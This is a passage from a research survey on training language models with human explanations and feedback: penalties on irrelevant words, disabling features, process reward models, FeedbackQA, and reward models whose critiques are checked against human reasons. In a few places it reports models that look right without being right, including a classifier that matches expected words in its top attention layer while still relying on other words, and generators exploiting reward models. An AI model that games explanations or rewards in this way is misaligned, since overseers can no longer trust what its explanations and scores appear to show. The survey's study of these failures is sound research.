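Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a loop they call explanation-based human debugging. The system shows an explanation, a person marks words, rules or learned features in it as relevant or irrelevant, and developers update the model.

In a 2016 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to correct a classifier trained on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts. The collection is full of accidental clues, such as the punctuation habits of frequent posters. Crowdworkers saw the most influential words for ten predictions and marked those that should not have mattered. The researchers then deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalised better after each of three rounds.

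Developers can also add training data. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the model chooses the examples that a person reviews. In CAIPI, introduced in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the model picks an unlabelled text and shows its prediction and the words it was based on. The person strikes out irrelevant words, and CAIPI adds copies of the text in which those words vary but the label stays the same. In the experiments that the survey covers, the corrections came from a simulation.

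If the model is simple enough, developers can change its parameters directly. In one study, researchers raised a word's weight by 20% for the class that a person said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other class. This worked, but it is unclear why, or whether 20% is the best amount. The remaining option is to change the training process, for example by adding a penalty. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which option suits which task or model.

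People tend to correct only the few words that surprise them most, and lay people are poor at adjusting numerical weights. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, lists as a principle that systems should always act on feedback, because people may stop giving it if it has no effect. This principle is hard to reconcile with a warning in the survey that fixes to individual predictions can together make the model worse.

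### A penalty for relying on the wrong word

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the training loss:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the classes and d over the parts of the input, such as words. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if a person marked input d as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change in that input would shift the predictions. The second term therefore penalizes the model for being sensitive to marked inputs, and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The third term keeps the model's parameters θ small.

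The loss does not reward sensitivity to relevant inputs. A confident model can have small derivatives even for the words that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large those derivatives should be.

For example, two versions of the passage classifier might each start with a score of −1 and add 3 if the passage contains a particular word, "travelers" for the first and "visa" for the second. A training passage on entry rules contains both words, so both classifiers give it a score of 2, or a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 that the passage answers the question. A person has marked "travelers" as irrelevant. With two classes, the derivative for a word of weight w is w · (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability. For "travelers" in the first classifier, this is 3 × (1 − 1.76) = −2.28, and its square is about 5.2.

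| | Relies on "travelers" | Relies on "visa" |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Penalty, with λ₁ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Probability that the pilots passage answers the question | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The table leaves out the third term because it is the same for both classifiers. Without the penalty, training would not favour either one. The penalty makes it favour the classifier that rejects the pilots passage, which contains "travelers" but not "visa".

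Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With a penalty on the squares, its test accuracy was about 96%, the same as the network reached on normal digits. In another test, they mixed flower measurements into data on breast cancer. Removing the flower measurements cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with the penalty.

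The researchers had planted these misleading clues, so they knew what to mark. A developer with real data has to find the clues first. Choosing λ₁ is also hard, because the usual method is to pick the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, and those data may contain the same clues. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

Marking a few examples can be enough. In a task with tiny coloured images, marking 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, switched the network from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included marked examples. For text, *ER-Test* (2022) reports that penalties based on the words people consider important can improve classifiers on unfamiliar data, even when only a few examples are marked.

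### When only the explanation changes

The main weakness of these methods is that correcting an explanation changes the model's decision only if the explanation is faithful. Otherwise, training may improve the explanation without changing the model's reasons for its answer.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) shows this happening. The researchers trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, penalising it when the words it appeared to rely on differed from those that human annotators had marked as relevant. They estimated which words it relied on from its top layer of attention, the weights that control how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. They then checked the result with other measures that follow a word's influence through the whole network.

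The table gives average results over 15 training runs. Agreement with the human-marked words is scored out of 100. The last column gives results when agreement was forced on attention rollout, a measure that combines all the attention layers.

| | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Forced agreement on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
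| Agreement, attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Agreement, DecompX (whole network) | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| Classification score, familiar reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Classification score, unfamiliar film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |

The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled agreement on that measure but did not change the other two. The classifier had apparently learned to attend to the expected words in its top layer while still using other words in lower layers. Someone inspecting the corrected explanation would have seen the right words and concluded that the problem was gone.

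Classification of unfamiliar reviews improved slightly, so the benefit that *ER-Test* describes may be real. But it cannot have come from greater reliance on the marked words, because that reliance barely changed on the other measures. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the classifier to rely on those words, its classifications got worse. They tested one kind of model on one task, and the words people mark may indicate sentiment less reliably than they think.

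The derivative that Ross and colleagues penalise is harder to cheat, because it measures the model's behaviour directly rather than the activity of one layer. But it covers only small changes to an input, and a network that is insensitive to those can still react to a large one, such as the removal of a word.

### Switching off learned features

A more direct correction is to remove part of the model. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used classifiers that condense each text into 30 learned features, or patterns, before choosing a class. They showed ten crowdworkers each feature as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most, and asked which class the cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with the way the classifier used a feature, the researchers set that feature's weights to zero and retrained the final layer. A disabled feature cannot affect the answer, so this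 correction changes how the model decides and not just the reasons it appears to have.

In one experiment, the classifiers separated posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. Many of the features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted often. Disabling about 14 of the 30 features lowered the classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original posts, but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects.

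Another experiment was meant to reduce gender bias in classifiers that predicted from a short biography whether a person was a surgeon or a nurse. Disabling about 11 features cut the gap between the genders in false positive rates from 0.250 to 0.163, and in false negative rates from 0.338 to 0.149.

In detecting abusive language, however, the crowdworkers' choices made gender bias worse. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers reasonably judged these features relevant to abuse, so the features stayed enabled. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This lowered most bias measures but also reduced F1 on the original dataset by 4 percentage points.

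If a feature mixes a good reason with a bad one, neither "relevant" nor "irrelevant" is the right label. The method also requires someone to inspect every feature. That is feasible for 30 features, but even BERT, a small language model from 2018, has 768 at the corresponding point.

### Human explanations as training data

People can also write out the right reasons for developers to train models on. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three ways to do this. The explanation can be a target that the model learns to produce along with its answer, an input that it receives before answering, or a prior that constrains what it may learn, as in the penalty from Ross and colleagues.

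Using explanations as targets did not improve accuracy in any of the studies of written explanations that Hase and Bansal reviewed. They found it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers. Researchers still train models this way, sometimes because they want the explanations themselves. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a model on human-written explanations and then has it produce labels and explanations for unfamiliar datasets.

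Hase and Bansal thought it more promising to use explanations as inputs. Their method retrieves explanations that people gave for earlier examples and adds them to the model's input with the new case. They first tried it on an artificial task, in which the label of a sequence of numbers depends on which of two particular numbers occurs more often. The explanations identify which numbers to compare. With 5,000 examples, the model reached 98% accuracy with explanations and about 62% without them. With 50,000 examples and no explanations, it reached 87%.

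On three real datasets, the same method gave no statistically significant improvement at any training set size. In one of them, TACRED, the task is to identify how two people or things in a sentence are related. With 5,000 training examples, adding explanations raised accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%, while doubling the number of examples without explanations raised it to 85.5%.

Hase and Bansal list six conditions for explanations to help a model, and suspect that the real datasets fail at least one. An explanation has to contain information that the model could not easily infer from the input. It must also be relevant to other cases, and the model must be able to retrieve it for those cases and interpret it. The part of the model that retrieves explanations and the part that uses them each need to work reasonably well before the other can learn. One explanation in their data, "Not all babies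 are blonde", is true and is enough to decide the case it was written for, but it would help with very few others.

The artificial task also included a misleading clue, a second pair of numbers whose counts always indicated the same label as the right pair in training but not in the test. A person would want to correct the reasons of a model that relied on this clue. Explanations did not teach the model to ignore it, even when they listed only the right pair. Accuracy stayed at about 75%, roughly what a model would get by accepting either clue.

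The result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that "a handful of explanations are oftentimes worth many labels", though both can be true of different tasks. Hase and Bansal used a fairly small model, RoBERTa, and predicted that later models would interpret explanations better but also need the information in them less.

### Why free text is harder

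All of these experiments concern classification, as does most of the work surveyed by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni. Lay people can easily judge whether a word is relevant to a topic, and the model makes only one decision per text.

A generator makes a decision at every token. With a 200-word passage and a 100-token answer, there are 20,000 pairs of an input word and an output token, and a rater could mark any of them "irrelevant". The word "travelers" may be a bad reason to choose the pilots passage but a good reason to write "you" a few words later. The penalty would therefore need a separate mask A for each output token, and few raters would complete even one mask.

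Generated text also has no single correct label, so developers cannot measure a correction's effect by counting correct labels, as they can with a classifier. A corrected generator may write a different answer that is neither clearly better nor clearly worse, and developers then have to ask raters again to learn whether the correction helped.

When the explanation is generated text, correcting it means giving the model a better text to imitate. The model can learn to write that text without changing how it answers, as happened when researchers used explanations as training targets.

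### Marking the steps of an answer

The nearest counterpart in text generation is process supervision, in which people mark each step of a model's written reasoning. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, so it would reward a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to maths problems. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the data they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, since these were the most useful for improving the model. In a smaller simulation, a similar selection method made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

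They used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Four steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.95 give 0.27, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Long solutions also tend to score lower, as ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60.

Each method had to choose the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and maths exams. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared models trained on identical solutions, which their best process reward model labelled in place of people. Feedback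 on steps gave better results than feedback on final answers at every dataset size.

An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that process and outcome supervision led to similar error rates on primary-school maths. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two studies' results to scale, because in their data a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

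They did not train a generator against the process reward model, so their results do not show how reliable it would remain under optimisation. The labels also record whether a step is correct, not whether the model relied on it. If the written steps did not produce the answer, marking them has the same weakness as marking words in an unfaithful explanation.

### Step labels without people

Marking steps by hand is expensive, and much of the later research is about avoiding it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the sources of step labels into human, automatic and semi-automatic, and describes a trade-off between accuracy and scale. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that a process reward model can learn without step labels.

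A common automatic method for checking steps has a model finish a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed when they start just before a step, but only one of eight when they start just after it, the step is probably wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these estimates depend on knowing the final answer. It also describes PRIME, which derives rewards for steps from labels on final answers, without separate step labels.

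Feedback on final answers is still attractive for training generators. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a trustworthy automatic check of the answer is hard to game but does not show which steps helped. Process reward models do show this, but they can be biased, and a generator can learn to exploit them. *VeriGate* therefore aims to add step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of the final check.

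Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, take step labels from inside a model. Their source is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The label for a step is

C = M + H − D

where M is the average probability that the model assigns to the sub-networks it selects, H is the same average for the start of the step, and D is how much the probability varies within the step. All three are rescaled within each solution. A high C means that the model routed the step confidently. A separate reward model learns to predict C from the text alone, and a generator then rewrites its solution from the lowest-scoring step onwards.

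This reward model came first or tied for first in all 30 combinations of five generators and six benchmarks. Its average lead over the best automatic alternative was 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the generator. Deng and colleagues did not compare it with a reward model trained on human labels. C measures confidence, so a step that the source model gets wrong with high confidence may still receive a high score. The benchmarks cover maths, code, general knowledge, logic and following instructions, with results that a program or an answer key can check. They do not include open-ended writing.

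## One dataset for better answers and for explanations

With FeedbackQA, the dataset that contains the question about US travel restrictions, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to use the same feedback both to improve answers and to generate explanations. Both uses worked to some degree, but they relied on different parts of the feedback. The researchers used the ratings to improve the choice of passages and the written reasons to train a model to write explanations.

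### Collecting ratings and reasons

Li and colleagues collected official guidance on Covid-19 from the World Health Organization (WHO) and from government websites in Australia, the UK, the US and the Canadian province of Quebec. Their dataset has 2,951 passages and 27,722 questions. Some questions came from the websites' own lists of frequently asked questions, and crowdworkers wrote others to fit a given passage. The researchers used this dataset to train a retrieval system for each source.

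Crowdworkers then saw a question with the system's top two passages. They rated each passage as "excellent", "good", "could be improved" or "bad", and wrote their reasons. Three workers judged each passage, and the dataset has 9,434 items of feedback. Li and colleagues collected no feedback for the Canadian website, to test whether feedback on the other sources would help there too.

The setting only imitates a system in public use. The questions were written in advance, and the workers passed a qualification test and earned 40 cents per item. Ordinary chatbot users give reasons much less often.

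Li and colleagues also analysed 100 of the written reasons. Almost all included a general verdict, such as that the passage answers the question directly. Reasons for high ratings usually also summarised the useful content, while reasons for low ratings described what was irrelevant or missing.

### A model that rates and explains

The researchers used the feedback to train a second model, a reranker, which reads a question and a passage. They built two versions of it from BART, a small language model. One writes an explanation and then predicts the rating from its internal state at the end of that text. The other predicts the rating directly.

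The reranker learns to predict the share of raters who chose each label. If two raters called a passage bad and one said it could be improved, the target is 2/3 for "bad" and 1/3 for "could be improved". The training data therefore preserve disagreements that a majority vote would discard.

When the system is in use, the retrieval system picks five candidate passages and the reranker helps to choose between them. The score of a passage A for a question Q is

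S(A) = P(A is the correct passage | Q) + P(rating is "excellent" | A, Q)

The first probability comes from the retrieval system and the second from the reranker. Suppose the pilots passage gets 0.5 from the retrieval system and 0.05 from the reranker, for a total of 0.55, while a passage on entry rules gets 0.3 and 0.6, for a total of 0.90. The passage on entry rules then moves to the top. Li and colleagues found that the probability of "excellent" worked better here than the average predicted rating.

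### How much the answers improved

The table gives the percentage of test questions for which the correct passage came first, averaged over the five sources. The stronger system is a newer retrieval system whose answers no crowdworker had judged.

| Data used to train the reranker | Original system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 64.75 | 67.42 |
| Original questions and passages | 65.98 | 68.33 |
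| Feedback | 66.59 | 69.12 |
| Both | 67.97 | 70.10 |

Feedback raised the original system's accuracy by 1.84 points, but a reranker trained only on the original data, without feedback, also gained 1.23 points. The gain from adding feedback to the original data is a better estimate of the value of feedback. That gain was 1.99 points for the original system and 1.77 for the stronger one.

The gains on the stronger system matter because developers replace their systems often, and feedback that helped only the system it was collected on would soon be useless. Accuracy also rose on the Canadian website, for which there was no feedback. But on the WHO website, the feedback reranker lowered the original system's accuracy from 81.2% to 77.1%.

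The baseline is also a problem, because the paper reports identical scores for the original system on the validation and test questions for all five sources. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the 1.84-point gain may compare results on different questions. The stronger system's scores do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that the feedback helped.

All the feedback results in the table come from the version of the reranker that predicts ratings directly, without using the written explanations. On the validation questions, it did slightly better than the version that explains first, by 68.91% to 68.68% with the original system and by 70.70% to 69.86% with the stronger one. Li and colleagues suspect that learning to rate through explanations is harder with so little data. Explaining first still gave better results than using no reranker.

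### Whether the explanations helped readers

To test the explanations, Li and colleagues gave crowdworkers 60 questions with passages and asked whether each passage was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Some workers saw only the question and passage. Others also saw a summary of the passage, an explanation by the model or an explanation by a human rater. Two workers judged every passage in each condition, and each worker took part in only one condition. Agreement is the correlation between the two workers' labels.

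| Shown with the passage | Judgements that were correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 0.31 |
| Summary | 74% | 0.30 |
| Generated explanation | 82% | 0.71 |
| Human explanation | 88% | 0.80 |

Generated explanations added about 0.125 to the probability of a correct judgement, as measured by decision utility, even though they did not show why the system had chosen the passage.

The sample is small, with 120 judgements per condition. Generated explanations led to 15 more correct judgements than no explanation. If every judgement were independent, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 23 percentage points. The differences between generated explanations and summaries, and between generated and human explanations, are small enough to be due to chance.

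A bigger problem is that the explanations often state the verdict. One describes a passage about wearing gloves as "excellent" and "a great answer". A reader could choose the right label by copying that verdict and ignoring the reason. The experiment had no condition in which workers saw only the model's predicted rating, so it cannot show how much the reasons added.

The agreement figures are consistent with people copying the verdict they read. Two people who read the same verdict will tend to choose the same label, even if the verdict is wrong. Summaries, which contain no verdict, left agreement almost unchanged. But summaries also don't compare the passage with the question, and that comparison may be what helped.

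"Correct" here means matching the original raters' label. Those raters also wrote the human explanations, so the 88% partly measures how well a reader can infer a rater's verdict from that rater's comment. The generated explanations imitate such comments, so they have a similar advantage.

Some explanations do give the reader something to check. For a question about whether students can work in aged care, the model explained that the passage covers only the precautions care homes should take. A reader can confirm this from the passage, unlike a bare rating of "bad". FeedbackQA's explanations imitated raters' comments, whereas Shu and colleagues later trained a model to generate explanations based on their effect on readers' decisions.

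### Preferences with written reasons

Most preference datasets still record only which response a rater chose, but several newer ones include reasons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released 7,118 comparisons with written justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which they describe as the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people.

Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. More than 6,400 annotators compared 40,476 pairs of responses and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. They were allowed to search the internet but not to use language models. In the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

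Researchers can also extract reasons from existing text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyReview*, had annotators turn 1,630 peer reviews of survey papers into scores for qualities such as readability, each with a supporting reason. A model trained on these data predicted the scores with a mean squared error of 1.38, compared with 2.28 for GPT-5.2, which was only prompted. This comparison does not show how much the reasons helped, since the trained model also learned from the scores and had extra information about the papers' references. In addition, 66% of the scores are −1 on a scale from −2 to +2, and always predicting −1 would give an error of about 1.44 over the whole dataset, close to the trained model's result.

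*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests written reasons more directly. It trained a language model to choose the better of two responses, with or without writing a justification first, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. The model scored 90.0% when it learned only the choice, but 88.1% when it also learned to write the human justification. Conventional reward models, which give each response a number, reached 92.7% when trained on the preferences alone, and up to 94.1% when separate helpfulness ratings were also used.

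This matches the pattern in FeedbackQA. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the reasons for a preference more effectively by itself than from human explanations. But when a model had to write explanations, using up to three justifications per comparison instead of one raised its accuracy from 86.1% to 88.1%. The researchers warn that other data could give a different result, because the dataset is small and its reasons follow no fixed structure.

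### Reward models that write a critique

A generative reward model writes a critique of the responses before it scores them or picks one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* compares such models with conventional reward models on two benchmarks. The best generative models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best conventional ones. Averaging the scores from 32 attempts raised the generative models' results to 85.5% and 78.6%.

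The gain is inconsistent. With only the English training data, the generative model scored 73.4% on JudgeBench and the conventional one 73.7%. The two kinds of reward model also started from different language models, because the generative method failed with the language model used for the conventional ones. A single critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as a conventional score.

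These results also do not show that human reasons helped. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list this work among methods that reward a model only for choosing the same response as people did, whatever critique it writes.

A model that chooses between only two responses can often be right for a bad reason. In tests, roughly a fifth to a third of leading models' correct choices came with critiques that missed or contradicted people's main arguments (26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Such mismatches were rare in mathematics, where a correct answer is hard to guess.

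*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second of two responses because the first left out the product's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but praised its emojis and its heading, which described the adverts as under 100 characters. It had not checked the length of either response.

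### Using human reasons to check a critique

Several methods from 2026 use people's reasons to check the model's critique instead of giving them to the model as text to imitate. For *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a language model extracts the main arguments from a human critique and from the reward model's critique, and measures how far they overlap. The reward is

R = 0 if the choice is wrong, 1 if it is right, and 1 + λ if it is right and the overlap is above one half

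where λ sets the value of a good critique. An incorrectly formatted output gets −1. A wrong choice earns no credit for its critique, and removing this rule made the reward model less accurate.

Human reasons make critiques easier to check. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini judged critiques correctly 86% of the time when it compared their main arguments with those in a human critique, but only 49% of the time when it had no human critique for comparison.

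*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* turns each human justification into a checklist and rewards the model for covering the points, with the most important ones early. It multiplies this reward by 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that picks the right response for entirely different reasons gets no reward. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model made choices that contradicted its own critique.

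*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also requires both a right choice and a matching reason. Its reference reasons are only partly human. For some comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro combined the reviews of several people. For others, which had no human reasons, it wrote the reasons itself from the two responses and a label for the better one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for just 12,000 of their 60,000 comparisons. A stronger language model turned those critiques into lists of points that a good critique should cover. They then trained another model to write such lists for all the comparisons. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and gets e wrong, its quality is

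q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If three points are right, one is omitted and one is wrong, q is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point lowers q more than an omitted one. The reward for a correct choice is 1 + λq.

Two other studies from late 2026 use related ideas. *Judging the Justification* (2026) ranks every judgement with the right choice above every judgement with the wrong one, then ranks judgements with the same choice by the quality of their reasons. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model on critiques written by a large language model, and uses the human reasons in HelpSteer3 to check the reward model's reasoning.

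### Did the reasons improve the scoring?

The table compares models trained on choices alone with models that also learned from reasons. All figures are percentages of correct choices. The tests and models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study and test | How it used reasons | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, RewardBench | Text to imitate | 90.0 | 88.1 |
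| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, seven tests | Check on the critique | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, RM-Bench | Check on the critique | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, JudgeBench | Check on the critique | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| *R-Align*, HelpSteer3, 14-billion-parameter model | Check on the critique | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| *EnGRICH*, seven tests, Qwen3-4B | Check on the critique, and hints for revising it | 65.9 | 69.2 |
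| *EnGRICH*, seven tests, Gemma3-12B | Check on the critique, and hints for revising it | 67.4 | 70.3 |

The 63.4% is the average of the seven scores in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The paper gives the average as 64.8%, which does not match those scores and would make the gain look larger.

Checking critiques against reasons has therefore worked better than imitating reasons, with gains of about one to six points. But the earlier methods did less well when *EnGRICH* retested them. With Qwen3-4B, training on choices alone and the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* both scored 65.9%, and the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* scored 66.3%. With Gemma3-12B, both earlier methods scored slightly below training on choices alone.

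The retest put the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* at a disadvantage, because that method needs a human reason for every comparison and could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 examples. The other method didn't have this disadvantage, since it used all of them. The gain of about three points for *EnGRICH* still needs an independent test. Some of it may come from the stronger model that wrote the lists, although results improved as the researchers increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000.

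Accuracy on known pairs may also understate the benefit. In *R-Align*, checking the reasons hardly changed the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3, but it cut the share of correct choices with a mismatched reason from 47% to 29%. When Lai and colleagues used the reward models to train a generator, its average score on eight benchmarks was 61.7 with the reward model trained on reasons and 59.4 with the one trained only on choices. Overoptimising against a reward model can expose flaws that a fixed test may miss, such as preferring good answers for their bullet points.

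These methods reward critiques for resembling human reasons, but that resemblance doesn't show that a critique caused the choice or that it helps a reader. There is some evidence that critiques are useful in practice, though the reader was another language model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the reward models' critiques. On a programming test, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct when the critiques came from the model trained on human reasons, compared with 82.3% when they came from the model trained only on choices.

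## Explanations people prefer and explanations that help them decide

A critique that resembles a human reason may not help its reader decide whether to accept an answer. Developers can instead train a model's explanations using people's preferences between them, or using the decisions people make after reading them. Preferences are easier to collect because a rater can choose between two explanations without anyone knowing the right answer, but people are poor judges of which explanations help them.

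### What people like and what helps them

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people pictures of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals.

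Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Their overall accuracy was about the same with either. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% with the ingredient lists. In one case the AI had mistaken churros for sweet potato fries, and the pictures of fries revealed the mistake.

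Preferences also changed with the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the similar meals.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Some participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer first and could then revise, and some had to wait 30 seconds. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% when the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs only partly reduced the harm from wrong advice. Across all questions, the designs did not significantly change accuracy.

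People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, and someone who accepts advice uncritically would probably trust the system more and make more mistakes. The designs that forced people to think received slightly lower average ratings for trust and preference, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that liking a design does not predict good decisions than that people dislike the designs that help them.

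Preferences did little better at predicting which instructions would help. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants chose which of two plans they expected to help more, then followed one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers worked out which plan had led to faster and more accurate answers, allowing for differences in skill.

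The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one maths problem, most people preferred a plan that used a basketball player's season totals. Only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan, which worked game by game.

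Individuals did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so differences in taste do not explain the result. Measurement error may explain some of it. People tried each plan only about seven times on average, so some plans that counted as more helpful probably were not.

### Turning decisions into a reward

An early attempt to train a model to write more useful explanations had little effect. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, counted an explanation as useful if readers answered a question wrongly before seeing it and correctly afterwards. Fewer than one in five explanations met this standard, and whether an explanation was useful was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly. The researchers then rewarded a model for explanations that helped another language model answer related questions.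 The trained model produced about 2% more useful explanations and 4% fewer misleading ones.

Shu and colleagues based the reward on the decisions of real readers, who judged whether a short social media post was written by a person or by AI. The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 summarise each one, then write a new post of similar length from the summary.

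Each explanation was a list of two to six hints beginning with "Look for", such as "look for informal emotive language". The hints did not include a verdict, whereas many explanations in FeedbackQA did. Three leading language models wrote the first explanations. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions on 2,712 of the texts and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

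The next step was to train a model, the "decision simulator", to predict these decisions. An existing language model, Qwen 3.6, processes a text and its explanation, and five small neural networks each use the resulting internal representation to estimate the probability that a reader will answer "AI". The simulator averages the five estimates.

The simulator had a log loss of 0.57 on texts it had not seen. Log loss measures prediction error and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A version trained without the explanations scored 0.67, about the same as always predicting the overall 60% share of "human" answers. Nearly all of the simulator's predictive power therefore came from the explanations. When two explanations of the same text had led to accuracies at least 25 percentage points apart, the simulator identified the better one 72.4% of the time.

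The generator was another copy of Qwen 3.6. It wrote eight explanations for each text in a separate training set, and the researchers trained it with GRPO. In the notation of the earlier sections, training maximised the average of

log P̂(s | x, e) − λ · log(π(e | x) / π₀(e | x)) − γ · length(e)

Here x is the text, e is the explanation and s is the true author, human or AI. The terms work as follows:

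- P̂(s | x, e) is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a reader answers correctly.
- The logarithm gives most weight to cases in which readers would probably go wrong. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 0.15.
- The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original generator π₀, with λ set to 0.04.
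- The third term discourages long explanations. With γ at 0.001 per token, 50 extra tokens cost 0.05, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of a correct answer from, say, 0.60 to at least 0.63.

The reward depends on the true author, but the generator's input does not include that label, so it has to learn from the text which hints will lead readers to the right answer.

### Decisions against preferences

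To compare this method with ordinary RLHF, Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations from 1,819 people. They fitted a reward model to these choices with the usual pairwise loss and used it to train the same generator. People preferred the trained generator's explanations to those from the leading models in 62.2% of 550 further comparisons.

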